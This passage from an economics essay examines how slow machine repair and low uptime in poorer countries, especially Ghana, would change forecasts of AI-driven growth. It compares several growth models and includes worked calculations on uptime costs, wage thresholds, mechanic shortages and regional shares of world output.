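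Acemoglu takes about 20% of the work in the economy to be open to AI, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. He multiplies this by the roughly 14.4% that AI saves on the cost of that work to get 0.66% over the decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu assumes AI will not improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years, and progress since then supports Binder's objection. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

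Repair would affect Acemoglu's estimate through one input, the 23% of AI-exposed tasks that are worth automating. That figure is based on American costs and wages, and it would be lower where broken machines stand idle for weeks.

### Forecasts built on American machines

Most forecasters who model machines in detail also use American figures. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links spending on chips to world output. It treats the world as one economy in which a single planner decides how much to invest. Machines and buildings lose 6.5% of their value a year by default, a rate based largely on American data. Users can set the rate anywhere from 0.3% to 20%, but they cannot set different rates for different places, such as Ohio and Wa East. The model also does not separate manual from mental work, which *GATE* lists as a limitation because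 AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world.

GATE has no term for uptime, but its default settings give a rough idea of the effect of downtime. Output rises with the stock of machines and buildings to the power 0.35. If uptime fell from 95% to 60% across an economy, the effective stock would fall by 37% and output by about 15%. In a standard growth model, the lower return would then reduce investment, leaving output about 22% lower in total. That is a serious loss for a country, but it would happen only once, and growth would continue.

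Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how quickly robots could build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that the first doubling of the robot population would take about a year. One of its methods is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. The paper assumes that the robot works day and night and does six times as much as an average American labourer, which is worth about $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. With 60% uptime, it would take just over eight. The paper then adjusts for the cost of new factories and for cheaper AI labour, but not for breakdowns.

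*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay that uses the same method as Binder, is the most explicit about upkeep. It uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others, how much equipment it holds and how fast that equipment wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free. At today's level of machine use, output would double in 1.1 years. If every plant ran nonstop, it would double in six months. In an economy on an emergency footing, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, doubling would take about ten months.

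Slow repair would lower these rates, but by less than one might expect. In this kind of model, growth is roughly what the machines produce minus what wears out. If machines ran only 60% as much as they do in America today, and wore out at GATE's 6.5% a year, growth would fall from 0.61 to about 0.34 a year. Output would then double in two years, still far faster than any economy has ever grown. The 0.61 figure treats labour as free. When the essay adds the cost of the robots and chips that would replace workers, the doubling time at today's level of machine use rises only from 1.1 to 1.2 years. But the essay assumes that machines can do every job, including a mechanic's, so its estimates don't cover the case where repair itself is the problem.

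*The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), models differences between countries and finds that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. In the model, the gap comes from how much of a country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the data and technology. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but don't close it. Machine repair is not one of these factors, though a country with poor infrastructure and few skilled workers will usually have limited repair capacity too.

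In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread across the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings around them. A forecaster who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor already allows for long delays, so they would change little because of repair problems, and less than someone who agrees with Binder.

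### Where repair enters the weak-link formula

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around weak links, the steps that others cannot easily replace. With a finite list of tasks, their formula for output is

Y = Z × [Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, αᵢ is how much the task matters, and Z covers all other sources of productivity. The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so even an infinite amount of one task gives only finite output. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), illustrates this by noting that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

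Either machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ × Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ × Lᵢ,

where K and L are the machines and workers on the task and the two ψs are how much each produces. Uptime, which I'll write as u here, would multiply the first term, because a broken machine produces nothing. A firm in the model automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. With uptime included, that happens when

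u × ψₖᵢ / r ≥ ψₗᵢ / w,

where r is the yearly cost of a machine and w is the wage.

How much slow repair matters depends on the other tasks. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and output starts at 1. Machines take over nine of them and multiply what gets done in each, while people do the tenth as before.

| Machines multiply nine tasks by | Output with machines always working | Output with 60% uptime | Loss |
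|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.9 | under 1% |

If machines do nine of ten tasks, the tenth limits output more and more as the machines improve, and breakdowns in the other nine reduce output less and less. If machines did the tenth task too, 60% uptime would cut output by 40% no matter how good they were.

But the tenth task might be repair. In that case, no improvement in the other nine could lift output above 10, and every delay in training mechanics would hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti mention "repair the computer" as an example of a task that did not always exist, and note that new tasks can lower output in this kind of model. They then leave such tasks out and treat the list as fixed.

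They also assume that once a machine has taken over a task, people never take it back. That seems reasonable for the United States over decades, but Ghana, where state tractors were abandoned, is a clear exception. Where repairs are hard to get, the share of work that is automated can fall.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections for the United States, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy came to resemble the computer industry, growth would explode, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth speeds up a lot only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic.

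They estimate that if American firms had kept adopting better machines after 1950, but only for tasks already automated by then, about 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from automating new tasks. If slow repair kept a poor country from doing that, better versions of the machines it already had would not make up for much of the loss.

### What 60% uptime costs

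A machine that works 60% of the time costs 1.67 times (1 / 0.6) as much per day of work as one that works all the time. If a machine costs $10,000 a year to own, a full year's work costs about $16,700 at 60% uptime. Where repair is good, uptime is about 95% and a full year's work costs about $10,500, so the work costs 58% more at 60% uptime.

The 1.67 figure applies only to the costs of owning a machine. It leaves out fuel, repairs and the cost of a breakdown at a critical time in the season.

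A 1.67-fold cost disadvantage can last a long time if the technology's price is steady. Tractors never became much cheaper, so an African owner had to wait for wages or crop prices to rise. Robots may be different, because their costs have been falling. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with its earlier forecast of 15 to 20%. A 15% annual decline would offset 60% uptime in about three years, and a 40% decline would do so in about one.

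The delay would be longer for a machine that breaks down constantly. The field robot in an earlier section had an uptime of 11% with slow repair, which makes each day of work nine times as expensive. If prices fell by 15% a year, they would take about 14 years to offset that, and at 40% a year they would take about four. Prices cannot fall for ever, since metal, motors and batteries cost money. But on these figures, slow repair looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier for machines that keep getting cheaper.

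### What a world total leaves out

Suppose AI triples output everywhere except in a region that produces 2% of the world's total. If the world starts at 100, full reach would bring it to 300. Without the region it reaches 98 × 3 + 2 = 296, which is 1.3% lower. In general, if the region's share is s and AI multiplies output elsewhere by g, the world total is lower by

s × (g − 1) / g.

However large g becomes, the shortfall can never exceed the region's share of output.

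World Bank figures for 2024 let us put real places in the formula. The shares below are rounded, and I've used market exchange rates.

| If AI triples output everywhere except in | Share of world output | Share of world population | World total lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | about 0.5% | about 8% (0.6 billion) | 0.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 1.8% | about 16% (1.3 billion) | 1.2% |
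| Low- and lower-middle-income countries | about 7.5% | about 46% (3.7 billion) | 5% |

So a forecast of world output that left out sub-Saharan Africa and its 1.3 billion people would be off by only about 1%, far less than the uncertainty in any of the forecasts above. But output per person is now about ten times as high elsewhere as in sub-Saharan Africa, and in this scenario it would be about 31 times as high.

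Market exchange rates understate what people in poor countries produce for themselves. If we adjust for local prices, sub-Saharan Africa's share of world output is about 3% and the shortfall rises to 2%, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

Assuming the region gains nothing from AI is also too pessimistic, since remote AI can reach its offices and clinics. If machines arrive but run at 60% uptime, the 22% loss from the GATE settings applies to only 1.8% of world output, so it reduces world output by about 0.4%.

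The calculation could be too optimistic because it leaves out how much the rest of the world depends on a few of the region's exports. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and South Africa produces a similar share of the world's platinum. If those mines stopped, the damage elsewhere could far exceed their share of world output, at least until buyers found substitutes. But limited local repair capacity is unlikely to stop them, because mining companies can afford to bring their own mechanics.

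### Sooner, but less widely

Older technologies suggest how AI automation might spread only partially. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner but have fallen further behind in how widely they use them. The average adoption lag fell from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about a decade for the internet.

The final version of their study, published in 2018, also estimates how this affected incomes. Late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the gap that opened between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century the gap widened mainly because poor countries used their technologies less. A forecaster who tracks only when each country gets its first robot would therefore be measuring arrival delays, which have been shrinking, and would miss differences in how much countries use robots.

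AI seems to be following the same pattern so far. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) compared the links to AI of sixteen lower-middle-income countries and four European ones, measured through trade, joint research and contacts between firms. It found a wide but narrowing gap. The data left out the poorest countries and did not measure how much people used AI. Usage figures in an earlier section show a much larger gap, with people in Singapore using Claude more than twenty times as much as people in Nigeria.

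Slow repair can't explain that difference in chatbot use. An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), lists as obstacles poor digital infrastructure, low levels of education and skills, and scarce finance. It adds that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most. Robots in poor countries will face similar obstacles as well as slow repair, so physical automation seems likely to show the same pattern more strongly, with a few early showpieces and little use elsewhere.

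I would not treat this as certain, because few of the technologies Comin and Mestieri studied got cheaper as fast as computing has. Mobile phones did, and they spread very widely in Africa.

### Rich countries are short of mechanics too

Repair takes up a surprising share of a rich economy. *Maintenance and Repair* (1999), by the economists Ellen McGrattan and James Schmitz, uses a Canadian survey that asked firms and governments what they spent on upkeep as well as on new equipment and buildings. Between 1961 and 1993, spending on upkeep averaged about 6% of Canada's national output, more than a quarter of what the country spent on new capital. Few countries collect such figures, so economists tend to overlook this spending.

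The survey is old and covers buildings as well as machines, but American employment figures also suggest that repair is a large activity. About six million people, or 4% of American workers, have jobs in installation, maintenance and repair.

Employers already say they can't find enough mechanics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for industrial machinery mechanics and similar workers to grow by 13% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs. Boeing forecast in 2025 that airlines would need about 710,000 new maintenance technicians worldwide over twenty years. These hiring forecasts don't prove a shortage, since most of the new technicians would replace people who retire or leave. Boeing also has an interest in getting more people trained. If mechanics were very scarce, their wages would probably rise until more people took up the trade.

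Still, repairs can take a long time even with the best support. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, disclosed that contaminated metal might have weakened parts in engines for the Airbus A320neo. Its parent company expected an average of 350 aircraft to be out of service between 2024 and 2026, and each engine to take 250 to 300 days to return. The airlines had money and trained staff, but the repair shops were short of space and parts.

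The number of mechanics matters a great deal for an industrial explosion. If the stock of machines doubled every year and each machine needed as much human upkeep as today's, the United States would need 12 million repair workers after one year, 48 million after three and 192 million after five, which is more than its whole labour force. Training an industrial mechanic can take several years, and the stock would double several times in that period.

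Binder answers this kind of objection by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could switch to the remaining task. Repair is about one job in 25, so by his logic output could grow 25-fold. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. That is plausible, but at the yearly doubling he describes, 25-fold growth would take less than five years, and it is hard to imagine retraining most of the workforce as mechanics in that time. A forecast of yearly doubling therefore implies that robots will do most repairs within a few years of the start, which nobody has yet shown they can do outside tidy conditions.

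Spare parts could also be scarce. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the supply of precision gearboxes now limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of these gearboxes, and they wear out. Makers commonly rate one compact type for 7,000 to 10,000 hours at full load, or about a year of continuous use. While gearboxes are scarce, using them to repair old robots leaves fewer for building new ones.

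### Low wages cost more years than slow repair

In poor countries, low wages may be a bigger obstacle to automation than repair. Working day and night, Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks where labour costs $30 an hour. Where labour costs 50 cents an hour, it takes about seven years even if it never breaks down, and more than eleven with 60% uptime.

Lower wages make the robot 60 times as expensive relative to a worker, and lower uptime makes it 1.67 times as expensive. If robot prices fall by 15% a year, they would take about 25 years to offset the difference in wages and about three to offset the difference in uptime. If prices fall by 40% a year, they would take about eight years to offset the first and about one to offset the second.

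The two problems combine. Suppose a robot lasts five years and has eight hours of work a day. If it never breaks down, it pays for itself where labour costs more than about $2 an hour. With 60% uptime, the threshold rises to about $3.40. Slow repair affects whether an employer buys the robot only when wages are between those two figures, because employers paying less wouldn't buy it anyway and those paying more would buy it despite the breakdowns. Wages in many middle-income countries are in or near this range, so repair might matter more in places like Ghana's cities or Indonesia than in the poorest villages.

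Robots will also be scarce for some time, and makers will sell them where they earn the most. Denain and Rivière think that even if demand surged at the end of 2027, makers could plausibly produce 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 only if several things went well. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. In the first years of any robot boom, a farmer in northern Ghana would therefore wait a long time for a robot, even if he had a good local mechanic.

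### More customers for mechanics, or dearer parts?

AI could also improve repair by making people richer. If remote AI raised incomes in Ghana's towns, people there would buy more food, farmers could pay more for ploughing, and more districts would have the 50 tractors of one make that kept a parts dealer in business in the earlier example. This has some historical support, since repair in Ghana grew once farmers wanted the machines.

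Cheaper machines only partly solve this problem. If a machine costs a tenth as much, its parts probably cost less too, and a dealer who earns a tenth as much on each machine needs 500 customers instead of 50. But owners can more easily afford a spare. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese firms now sell small four-legged robots for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. If each machine works 60% of the time, an owner with two will have at least one working 84% of the time, if they fail independently. Buying a spare is a reasonable way to cope with slow repair at $1,600, but not at $30,000.

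But the early years of an AI boom could make repair worse in poor countries. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery, the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and firms to build new robots and factories with resources that would otherwise go to replacing worn-out equipment. A roadside mechanic in Ghana would then be bidding against robot makers for bearings and pumps. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), the first gains in demand from AI have gone to countries in the technology supply chain, which includes few poor countries.

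### Losing the work without getting the machines

The worst outcome for a poor region is that robots elsewhere take over its export work while it gets few robots itself. Andersson Lipcsey reviews research suggesting that automation could bring factory work back to rich countries and cut foreign investment in poorer ones. Binder's calculations also support this concern, because the automated economy he describes needs no labour from elsewhere.

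The evidence so far on how robots in rich countries affect poorer ones is mixed. The economist Marius Faber found in 2020 that robots in the United States had reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that exported to it. But a World Bank team of Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that rich countries that used more robots imported more from poorer countries in the same industries, because the extra output needed extra materials and parts. Both studies cover robots that replaced only some of the work in a factory, so they are weak evidence about robots that could replace all of it.

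AI's effects on services could be gentler. Wingender, one of the economists behind the IMF model, expects AI to have a large impact in work that countries don't trade, and a more productive hospital in Germany doesn't take business away from a factory in Ghana.

The worst outcome would hardly show in world output figures. Suppose AI tripled output everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa, where output fell by a fifth because export orders disappeared. World output would be 1.3% lower than if the region's output had also tripled, compared with 1.2% lower if the region's output had not changed, but the region's 1.3 billion people would lose a fifth of their income.
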